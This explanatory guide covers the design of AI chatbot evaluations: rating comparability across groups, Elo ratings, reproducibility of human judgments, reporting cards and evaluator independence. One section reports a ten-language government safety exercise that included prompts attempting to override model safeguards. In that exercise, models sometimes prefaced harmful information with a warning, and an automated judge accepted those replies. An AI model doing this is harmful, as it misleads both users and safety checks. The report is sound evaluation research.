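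Whether offsetting is fair depends partly on who gains and who loses. A claimant may accept a slower chatbot if it gives clearer answers, because the person who waits longer also gets the clearer answers. But Chatbot A's accurate advice doesn't help a blind claimant who can't read it. The council could set a limit for each serious risk, reject any chatbot that exceeds one, and average only the scores of those that remain. With a limit of 6, it would reject Chatbot A.

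Even a sensible limit can do harm if the council applies it without looking at the alternatives. Chatbot A gives wrong advice less often, so rejecting it could cost other claimants money. If the council keeps a well-staffed phone line for people who can't use the chatbot, the 8 becomes much less serious. But if it plans to close the line to save money, no accuracy score should make up for it.

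## Comparing results across models, groups and places

The council could choose between Chatbot A and Chatbot B because it had scored both for the same risks. It would be harder to tell whether its own chatbot serves deaf claimants as well as hearing ones, or whether it is worse than a neighboring city's chatbot, which a separate study found helpful in 71% of conversations.

### What can differ besides the model

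When the same people rate two models' replies to the same questions, a strict rater lowers both averages, but the gap between them remains. The evaluators should still hide which model wrote each reply and vary the order. They also have to decide whether to give both models the same prompt or the prompt that suits each best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) allows either choice, depending on the purpose of the test, but recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model.

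When deaf and hearing claimants rate the same chatbot, a difference in how strictly the two groups rate no longer cancels out. If deaf claimants give it 3.1 out of 5 on average and hearing claimants give it 3.8, the replies may be less useful to deaf people. But deaf claimants may also rate more harshly, or the two groups may understand "helpful" differently.

The neighboring city's study used different raters, questions and scoring rubric from the council's. Samiksha's languages also differed from one another in raters and questions. The council's 62% counts only conversations that met four criteria. If the neighboring city required only three, its chatbot could be worse despite scoring 71%. The cities could exchange 100 conversations each and score them with both rubrics. This would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring, but not whether one city's claimants ask harder questions.

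### Whether a question means the same to each group

Two groups' scores are comparable only if the question measures the same thing in both, a property known as measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains it with a standard model from psychology, which in words is:

rating = starting point + slope × true opinion + chance

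People who are reluctant to criticize have a higher starting point, and people who avoid the ends of a scale have a lower slope. Strong invariance requires the starting point and slope to be the same in every group. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only the same slope.

Suppose three groups all think that one chatbot deserves a 2 and another a 4. One group gives those ratings. A stricter group takes half a point off each rating and averages 1.5 and 3.5, so the gap between the chatbots is still 2. A group that avoids extremes averages 2.5 and 3.5, which halves the gap. With metric invariance, evaluators can therefore compare how strongly each group prefers one model to another, but not how satisfied each group is.

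Researchers usually test for invariance by asking several questions about the same topic and checking whether people with similar overall views answer each one alike, whichever group they belong to. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) did this for seven questions about AI agents in online dating, which people answered in English or another language. Two questions, both about dealing with someone else's agent, worked differently in the two versions. When the analysis treated all seven as equivalent, language seemed to make almost no difference. Once it allowed for the differences in those two questions, the English group was more receptive to other people's agents. The study's main conclusions hardly changed, so a failed test doesn't always invalidate a comparison.

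Many evaluations use only one question, such as "How helpful was this answer?", so there is no other question to compare it with. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a method for testing single questions, but recommends using several where possible. The method can't distinguish between a group's opinions varying more and the question measuring them less precisely.

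Simulated participants are a poor substitute for people in these tests. *GYROval* (2026) cites a comparison of questionnaire answers from people and language models. Response bias, the tendency to answer in ways that have little to do with the question, explained 9% to 16% of the variation in people's answers and 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers.

Some of the gap between scores in two languages may also be noise. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a paper on bias tests, found no earlier cross-language study that had measured how much scores differ when the language stays the same.

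### Remedies and what they assume

**Using the same raters for every model** assumes that their standards stay the same from the first reply to the last. This method is hard to extend to two languages, because only bilingual people can rate both, and they may judge a reply differently from someone who speaks only Telugu.

**Pairwise choices.** If people simply say which of two replies is better, it no longer matters that one group never gives a 5. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a rating for each AI model. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, a model's expected share of wins against a rival is:

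1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

On the Elo scale, a model that beats another 70% of the time is rated about 147 points higher. The method assumes that models can be ranked on a single line, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. The ratings are also relative and don't measure how good any model is in absolute terms. Deaf and hearing claimants might both prefer one chatbot to another 70% of the time, even though hearing claimants find both useful and deaf claimants find neither usable.

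*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) used pairwise choices by AI judges to rate how well 17 models could write like members of particular Reddit communities. DeepSeek-R1 rated highest, with 812 points, and the lowest-rated model had −509. Because the judges were AI models, the ratings don't show which model the communities themselves would prefer. DeepSeek-R1 was also the worst of the 17 at recognizing which community a set of preferences came from, so its high rating is weak evidence that it understood the communities.

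**Anchor items.** These are shared answers that every group rates alongside its own material. If one group rates them lower, the evaluators treat the difference as strictness and subtract it. Suppose two groups of claimants each rate a chatbot's replies to their own questions, plus the same 20 shared answers, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's replies | 3.2 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
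| Shared answers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| **Chatbot minus shared answers** | **0.4** | **0.3** | **−0.1** |

Group B seems happier with the chatbot than Group A by 0.7 points, but it also rated the shared answers 0.8 points higher. After correcting for that difference, the chatbot scores 0.1 points higher with Group A.

The correction works only if the shared answers are equally good for both groups. Suppose several of them tell claimants to phone the council, and many people in Group A are deaf. Group A's low ratings then partly reflect advice that doesn't suit them. If the shared answers really are 0.5 points worse for Group A, strictness explains only 0.3 of the 0.8 points, and the chatbot does 0.4 points better with Group B. Even a real difference of 0.1 points in the quality of the shared answers would eliminate Group A's lead.

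Evaluators should ask people to explain their ratings of the shared answers, and drop any answer that suits one group better. The shared answers should include both good and bad ones, because subtraction corrects for strictness only if a strict group is equally strict with both. A corrected gap is also less precise than the four averages used to calculate it. If each average has an independent margin of error of 0.1, the gap has a margin of 0.2, which is larger than Group A's lead.

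Finding reliable anchors is difficult even in school math. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the same 250 problems in 11 languages. They used the quarter of the problems whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages as anchors. Compared with their English versions, 34% to 63% of the other problems, depending on the language, were harder or easier than the anchors predicted. If translation made all the anchors equally harder, the results would wrongly suggest that the models were worse in that language. Judgments about whether a reply is respectful probably carry over less well than arithmetic does.

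A statistical model with rater effects can estimate how strict each rater is if the raters have scored some of the same chatbots. Suppose Ana gives Chatbot X a 4 and Chatbot Y a 3, while Ben gives Y a 2 and Chatbot Z a 2. Ben rated Y one point lower than Ana did, so the model adds a point to his ratings, which puts Z level with Y. This assumes that Ben is equally strict with every chatbot. If he is harsh only on Y, the correction makes Z's score too high. If he and Ana had rated no chatbot in common, the model could not separate his strictness from Z's quality. Singapore's nine-country challenge had this problem, since each country's own annotator graded the responses in its language.

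An evaluation can combine a shared set of questions with local ones. For example, five cities could all use the same 100 questions about national disability benefits, while claimants in each city write 50 more about local housing support. The cities can compare their chatbots on the shared questions, provided these mean the same thing everywhere, and each city can use its local questions to improve its own chatbot. They shouldn't add the two scores together, because a city with easy local questions would rise in the ranking.

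### Ten languages, two models

NAAIMES, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, attempted a comparison across languages in early 2025. According to NIST, members had documented their methods in an earlier pilot so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 exercise, which covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's safeguards. Singapore's institute ran all the prompts on two models that are now old, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. A third model rated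 whether each response was acceptable, and people from the institutes checked its ratings using a guide from Singapore.

Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's to be acceptable. Responses were generally slightly less safe in other languages than in English. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, an early summary, reported that the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages. But reviewers disagreed with the automated judge on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on no more than 5% in four other languages. Often, the judge had accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

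The judge's leniency also distorted the comparison between the two models. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts for 400 prompts in Japanese.

| | Acceptable according to the judge | Acceptable according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Model 2 | 97% | 93% |

The gap between the models was 7.5 percentage points according to the judge and almost 13 according to people, so the judge's errors didn't cancel out even though it rated both models. The human figures aren't fully independent, however, because the Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts and which model had written each response. Vij and colleagues recommend blind annotation, but *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that annotators in the network's next exercise could again consult the AI judges' verdicts.

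Translation changed what some prompts tested. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which made the request more innocent. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test copyright for the Cantonese annotator, who was applying Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright expired in 2016.

The models didn't always reply in the language of the prompt. One replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts, and one did so for more than 75% of the Telugu prompts. A Telugu safety score therefore partly measures the safety of English replies. Some Telugu replies were so garbled that they counted as harmless, although they would have been useless to a person who needed help.

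Annotators also judged replies differently. English and French annotators read similar replies about disabling copyright protection, and only the French annotator thought the instructions were detailed enough to use. Farsi and Telugu had one annotator each, while Korean had four reviewers, who sometimes disagreed sharply or changed their minds. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the replies. But a reply can differ because the translation changed the question, so that figure doesn't show that safeguards caused the mismatches. The exercise is good evidence that testing only in English misses failures, but weak evidence for ranking the other nine languages. If all the annotators had also judged the same 50 English replies, the network could have estimated how strict each annotator was.

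*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* raises a different objection, that the institutes leading the exercises also controlled the tools. In the later exercise, on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own instruments. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Public records can't show whether the division of work caused this, or whether Kenya wanted a larger role. The paper proposes that each participant lead at least one category of harm and choose its metrics and scoring. In a core-and-local design, this would let local evaluators control more than the wording of questions.

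### The dispute over a common scale

People who buy or regulate AI need to compare models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) argues that agreed methods should make evaluations more comparable and help governments and businesses assess AI. Weidinger and colleagues point to car safety in the United States, where a public agency measures handling and braking against government standards and its monitoring has led to recalls of millions of vehicles. Without shared tests, each developer can publish the results that make its own model look good. Groups that a system serves badly also need comparable results to prove that it works worse for them than for other people.

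Critics object that a common scale can erase the differences local evaluators set out to study. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a leaderboard that ranks speech-recognition systems by their average word error rate across many unrelated tests. People who stutter have asked for more control over whether transcripts keep their repetitions. In another study, people with aphasia, a language disorder, preferred transcripts without repetitions. The same transcript could therefore suit one person but not another, which an average error rate hides. The paper also warns of "value capture", in which people start to pursue a number instead of the values it was supposed to represent.

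Neither side wants to abandon the other's methods. Teleki and colleagues would keep overall scores, but pair each with an evaluation in which the people affected decide what counts as success. NAAIMES acknowledges that automated grading can push evaluators toward whatever machines can score easily. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures. Participants in the discussions did not agree on how flexible report templates should be.

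Survey researchers similarly disagree about how strictly to require invariance. *GYROval* cites a widely used index of "emancipative values", only one part of which measured the same thing across countries. Welzel, who created the index, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. An imperfect scale can still reveal large differences, but it is a poor basis for choosing one model over another because of a one- or two-point lead.

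A regulator can sometimes set standards for AI models without ranking them. For example, it could require every benefits chatbot to give the right deadline at least 95% of the time, and let claimants in each city set their own standard for clear advice. Cities could then compare their deadline results. The clarity results would show only whether each chatbot satisfied claimants in its own city, which is what each council needs to know before using it. However, a city with low standards might accept a confusing chatbot, and its claimants might not realize that people elsewhere were getting clearer advice.

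## Repeating an evaluation

Suppose the council evaluates its chatbot again a year later and finds that 56% of conversations were helpful, down from 62%. The chatbot may have become worse, or claimants may have asked harder questions. The drop may also be due to chance, which can produce a gap of almost seven percentage points when each evaluation uses 400 randomly chosen conversations.

### Kinds of repetition

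The simplest check is to re-run the analysis on the same data. Someone outside the team takes the original 400 conversations and verdicts and tries to get 62% again. If they can't, the team made a mistake or left a step out of its report. Even this check often fails. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) cites an attempt to reproduce eight papers from a 2021 language-processing conference, in which only 25% could be reproduced.

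Repeating the study means collecting new conversations and having new advisers and claimants judge them by the same definition. This tests whether the result depended on the people who took part the first time.

Transferring a finding means testing whether it holds in another setting, such as a city with different benefit rules. If only 45% of conversations are helpful there, the original finding could still be right for the first city.

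Researchers use "reproducible" loosely. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) sorts the word's uses into eight topic areas. Evaluators who call their findings reproducible should therefore state what was repeated.

### Standards for qualitative work

A workshop can't be repeated exactly, because the original participants have already heard one another's arguments and a new group will have different ones. In *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed four standards for qualitative research.

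**Credibility** is how well the findings fit the participants' experience. Evaluators can improve it by spending more time with participants, asking them to correct the findings, looking for cases that don't fit, and comparing different kinds of evidence. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 papers about systems built on language models. Fewer than half combined quantitative and qualitative methods to study both the system's abilities and its performance in use.

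**Transferability** is how far a finding applies in other settings. Only someone who knows the other setting can judge that, so evaluators need to describe their own setting in enough detail to allow the comparison. If claimants disliked the chatbot because they shared phones with relatives, a reader in another city needs to know about the shared phones.

**Dependability** requires a research process that an outsider can follow. Interview questions and codebooks usually change during a study, so the team should keep a dated log of each change and the reason for it.

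**Confirmability** means the findings come from the data and not from the evaluators' wishes. An auditor should be able to trace each theme to passages in the transcripts. The evaluators should disclose any stake in the results.

A team can meet these standards and still reach the wrong conclusions. It may keep a perfect log of a poor interpretation, and participants may approve a summary out of politeness. The standards mainly give skeptical readers a record they can check.

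### What changes between runs

| What may change | How to detect it | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind a product name | Ask the same 50 questions every week, several times each | Use a fixed version if the supplier offers one; record dates and save every reply |
| The participants | Invite some of the first group back alongside new people | Keep the same recruitment rules and report who dropped out |
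| The facilitator | Assign groups at random to two facilitators and compare the results | Write a shared guide and practice with it |
| The instructions | Compare the saved texts word by word | Fix the wording before testing starts |
| The automated judge | Have it rescore old replies that people have already scored | Keep the same version, prompt and settings |

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. Asking each test question several times helps distinguish such a change from ordinary variation in a model's answers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues) reports that estimates of a model's reliability are usually based on at most a few replies per question.

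When a judge changes, rescoring old material with the new judge shows how much of the change in results comes from the judge. Suppose an automated judge rates 62% of the council's conversations as helpful one year, and its replacement rates 70% as helpful the next. If the new judge rates 68% of the first year's conversations as helpful, six of the eight points come from the change of judge.

Bringing participants back can show whether they give the same answers twice, but they may remember the first session. None of the papers that Ma and colleagues reviewed included such a test. The effect of the facilitator is harder to check. If two facilitators run four groups each, their results could differ by chance, so recordings of the sessions may reveal more than the scores. The study of red-teaming instructions found that instructions affect results even when they look interchangeable.

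A single repeat a year later may come too late to help anyone. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that governments should evaluate AI systems continually, and that existing US law on procurement and performance measurement gives them authority to do so. The council could run its 50 questions weekly and repeat the full study yearly or after a major update.

### How often human evaluations can be repeated

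The best evidence comes from ReproHum, a UK-funded project in which laboratories repeated published evaluations of language software. It fed into a series of shared tasks called ReproNLP. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) report the latest round, which they expect to be the last, in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*.

They measure how far scores moved with CV\*, a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. For two results, CV\* is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their average, after the scale is shifted to start at 0. In one study, people rated the readability of questions about children's stories from 1 to 5. A system scored 4.71 originally and 3.85 in the repeat. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 3.71 and 2.85. The gap is 0.86 and the average is 3.28, so CV\* is about 26.

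Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. By that standard, of the 26 quality ratings that laboratories repeated between 2023 and 2025, 8 had good repeatability, 13 medium and 5 poor. The 2025 round covered six of them:

| What people judged | Average CV\* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| How informative a summary was | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
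| Which paraphrase was closest in meaning (two repeats) | 4.1 | 6 of 6 both times |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of a summary (two repeats) | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

The readability ratings fell a lot, but the systems kept their order. Someone could have relied on the original study to choose the best system, but not to check that a system scored at least 4. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated an evaluation by having people rank three explanations of fact-checks for each of 40 inputs. Its results also differed from the original ones, though only slightly, and supported the original conclusions.

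The results for scientific definitions were much harder to reproduce. In the original study, two raters agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of three systems' definitions contained errors. Two new raters found 57%, 51% and 54%, so the system with the fewest errors became the one with the most. Checking scientific facts is hard, and with only two raters, one careless or unusually strict person can change the results a lot.

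Studies with more raters generally repeated better. Of the eight ratings with good repeatability, six gave people three choices or fewer. Comparing outputs was also more repeatable on average than scoring them separately (a CV\* of 16.35 against 23.06, where lower is better), and the two least repeatable ratings asked people to count things. These patterns come from only 26 ratings, which differed in many other ways. CV\* also exaggerates small movements near the bottom of a scale. If an average rank moves from 1.38 to 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 2, CV\* is 34, but the same movement from 1.88 to 1.77 gives 13.

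These results may be better than usual because the original researchers agreed to take part and supplied detailed information. In the first batch, the organizers tried to resolve every unclear detail. They later gave this up as infeasible, reasoning that a sound evaluation should give similar results despite minor differences. The studies were also short rating tasks, so they provide little evidence of how repeatable workshops or months of field testing would be.

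### More items or more raters

An evaluator who is limited to 1,000 ratings has to choose between having a few people rate each of many replies and having many people rate each of a few replies. Korn and Welty (2026) compare this to reviewing a restaurant in *Building better AI benchmarks*, where a thousand people could each try one meal or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals.

The best choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose that on average 70% of claimants find a chatbot's reply acceptable, but the share varies between replies with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If every rating comes from a different person, the margins of error are:

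| How the council uses 1,000 ratings | Margin for the overall share | Margin for a single reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 replies, 1 rater each | 3 points | No estimate possible |
| 200 replies, 5 raters each | 4 points | 40 points |
| 20 replies, 50 raters each | 11 points | 13 points |

The council wants to know both the overall share and how much claimants disagree about sensitive replies. It could collect one rating for each of 600 replies, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for the overall share. The other 400 ratings could go to eight sensitive replies, with 50 claimants judging each.

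Pandita and colleagues found a similar trade-off when comparing models. They simulated ratings based on real datasets, with one model slightly worse than the other. They then looked for the fewest ratings that would reliably show the difference. For DICES, the set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, comparing models by majority vote took 1,000 conversations with one rating each. Comparing the full spread of opinion took about 500 ratings, with 80 people rating each of about six conversations. They did not test this by collecting new data, and six conversations can't cover many situations.

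An earlier study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), found that rankings were more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice. This fits the majority-vote result, but it doesn't show what 50 raters per document would add.

All these figures are too optimistic when a few people do most of the rating. Suppose the council's raters differ in strictness with a standard deviation of ten points. If the same five people rate all 200 replies, the margin for the overall share grows from 4 points to about 10. With 50 people rating 20 replies each, the margin is about 5. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), allowing for this effect raised the number of ratings needed for one comparison of toxicity judgments from 500 to 2,500.

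### What to publish

The SPHERE evaluation card has five questions. The council could fill it in like this:

| Question | The council's answer |
|---|---|
| What is being evaluated? | Whether the whole chatbot service enables claimants to take the right next step in time |
| How? | Four yes-or-no criteria applied to 400 real conversations, plus interviews |
| Who takes part? | Welfare-rights advisers, and claimants from outside the project |
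| When, and for how long? | A three-month pilot |
| How do the evaluators validate it? | Two advisers judge independently; later claims provide a check on the verdicts |

Ma and colleagues asked two doctoral students to plan a repeat of a study from outside their own field, then to revise the plan after seeing the study's card. One student had overlooked the automated evaluation and a case study, and added both. This is encouraging, but the student might have noticed the omissions on a second look even without the card. They also warn that busy researchers may write as little as possible in such forms.

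A card gives an overview but not enough detail to repeat the evaluation. The council would also need to publish the model version and settings, the recruitment message, the facilitator's guide, the scoring guide with examples, the codebook, the judge's prompt and the analysis code. It should say which people and conversations it excluded, and why.

Newer schemes make missing details easier to see. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a disclosure card to address weak reproducibility, accessibility and governance in current reporting. The EvalEval coalition, hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, has built a public collection of benchmark results called Evaluation Cards, which held 101,955 results for 5,816 models in June 2026. According to the coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of results leave out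 at least one detail of the setup, most commonly the limit on output length and the settings that control word selection.

The EvalEval Coalition marks missing details as "not reported" and never guesses them. It keeps developers' own results separate from outside evaluators' results and dates each version of the data. Community evaluators could adopt the same practices, though they would need extra fields for recruitment, pay and facilitation.

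### Openness, privacy and secret tests

Publishing everything from an evaluation would make it easier to check but could expose the people who took part. An interview that mentions a late payment, a disability and a landlord may identify someone even without a name. Ratings can also identify people. To adjust for how strict each rater is, analysts need to know which ratings came from the same person, and public datasets often omit this. A random ID for each rater would be enough, but it may still reveal who the rater is if it links their age, ethnicity and a hundred answers.

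The council could publish the counts, codebook and approved excerpts, and let researchers apply to see the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. If a claimants' group owns the transcripts, an outside analyst could work on the group's computer and take away only the results. The group and the council should agree in advance on the grounds for refusing access, since either might be tempted to keep out a critic.

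Test questions need protection too, since developers could train models on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and model owners equally need privacy from each other.

The council could publish each year's questions after replacing them. Until then, an independent reviewer could inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. The council could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. Once the questions are released, outsiders can use the fingerprint to check that they are the ones the council used. The scoring criteria can usually be public from the start, because claimants benefit if a developer trains a chatbot to state deadlines correctly.

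### The evaluator's independence

A repeatable evaluation can still mislead if the developer chose the questions or suppressed the bad results. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticized the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Leading AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure that the resulting evaluations are useful. An evaluator might spend a month inside a company and see only what its staff choose to show. Readers therefore need to know what the evaluators asked for, what the company refused, and who could change the report.

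In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* called for evaluators to have full editorial control. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Evaluators should also disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's more detailed standard has serious gaps. It doesn't cover recent employment or pending job offers, and it lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also can't stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. Readers can't judge the risk from such ties unless evaluators disclose them, though the ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, and former employees may know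 best where to look for problems.

### A checklist for a finished report

1. **Definition.** Do the evaluators say what they measured, precisely enough for someone to disagree?
2. **People.** Who took part, how did the evaluators find them, and who is missing?
3. **System.** Which model version, settings and dates do the results cover?
4. **Materials.** Can outsiders read the instructions, questions and scoring guide, or has an independent person inspected them?
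5. **Validity.** What evidence links the scores to the quality in the headline?
6. **Disagreement.** How often did raters differ, and what did the evaluators do about it?
7. **Uncertainty.** Is the claimed difference larger than chance and a change of raters could explain?
8. **Interpretation.** Can readers trace qualitative findings to excerpts, including ones that don't fit?
9. **Repetition.** Has anyone repeated the work, and did the scores hold or only the order?
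10. **Setting.** Do the conclusions stay within the places and uses that the evaluators studied?
11. **Independence.** Who paid, who chose the tests, and what jobs, investments or future access could the evaluators lose?
12. **Freedom to publish.** Could the developer edit, delay or block the report?

Few reports will do well on every question, and the gaps matter more for some claims than for others. Twelve interviews can be good evidence that a chatbot confuses some claimants even without a margin of error, but a ranking of twelve chatbots that lacks one is a poor reason to buy the top one.
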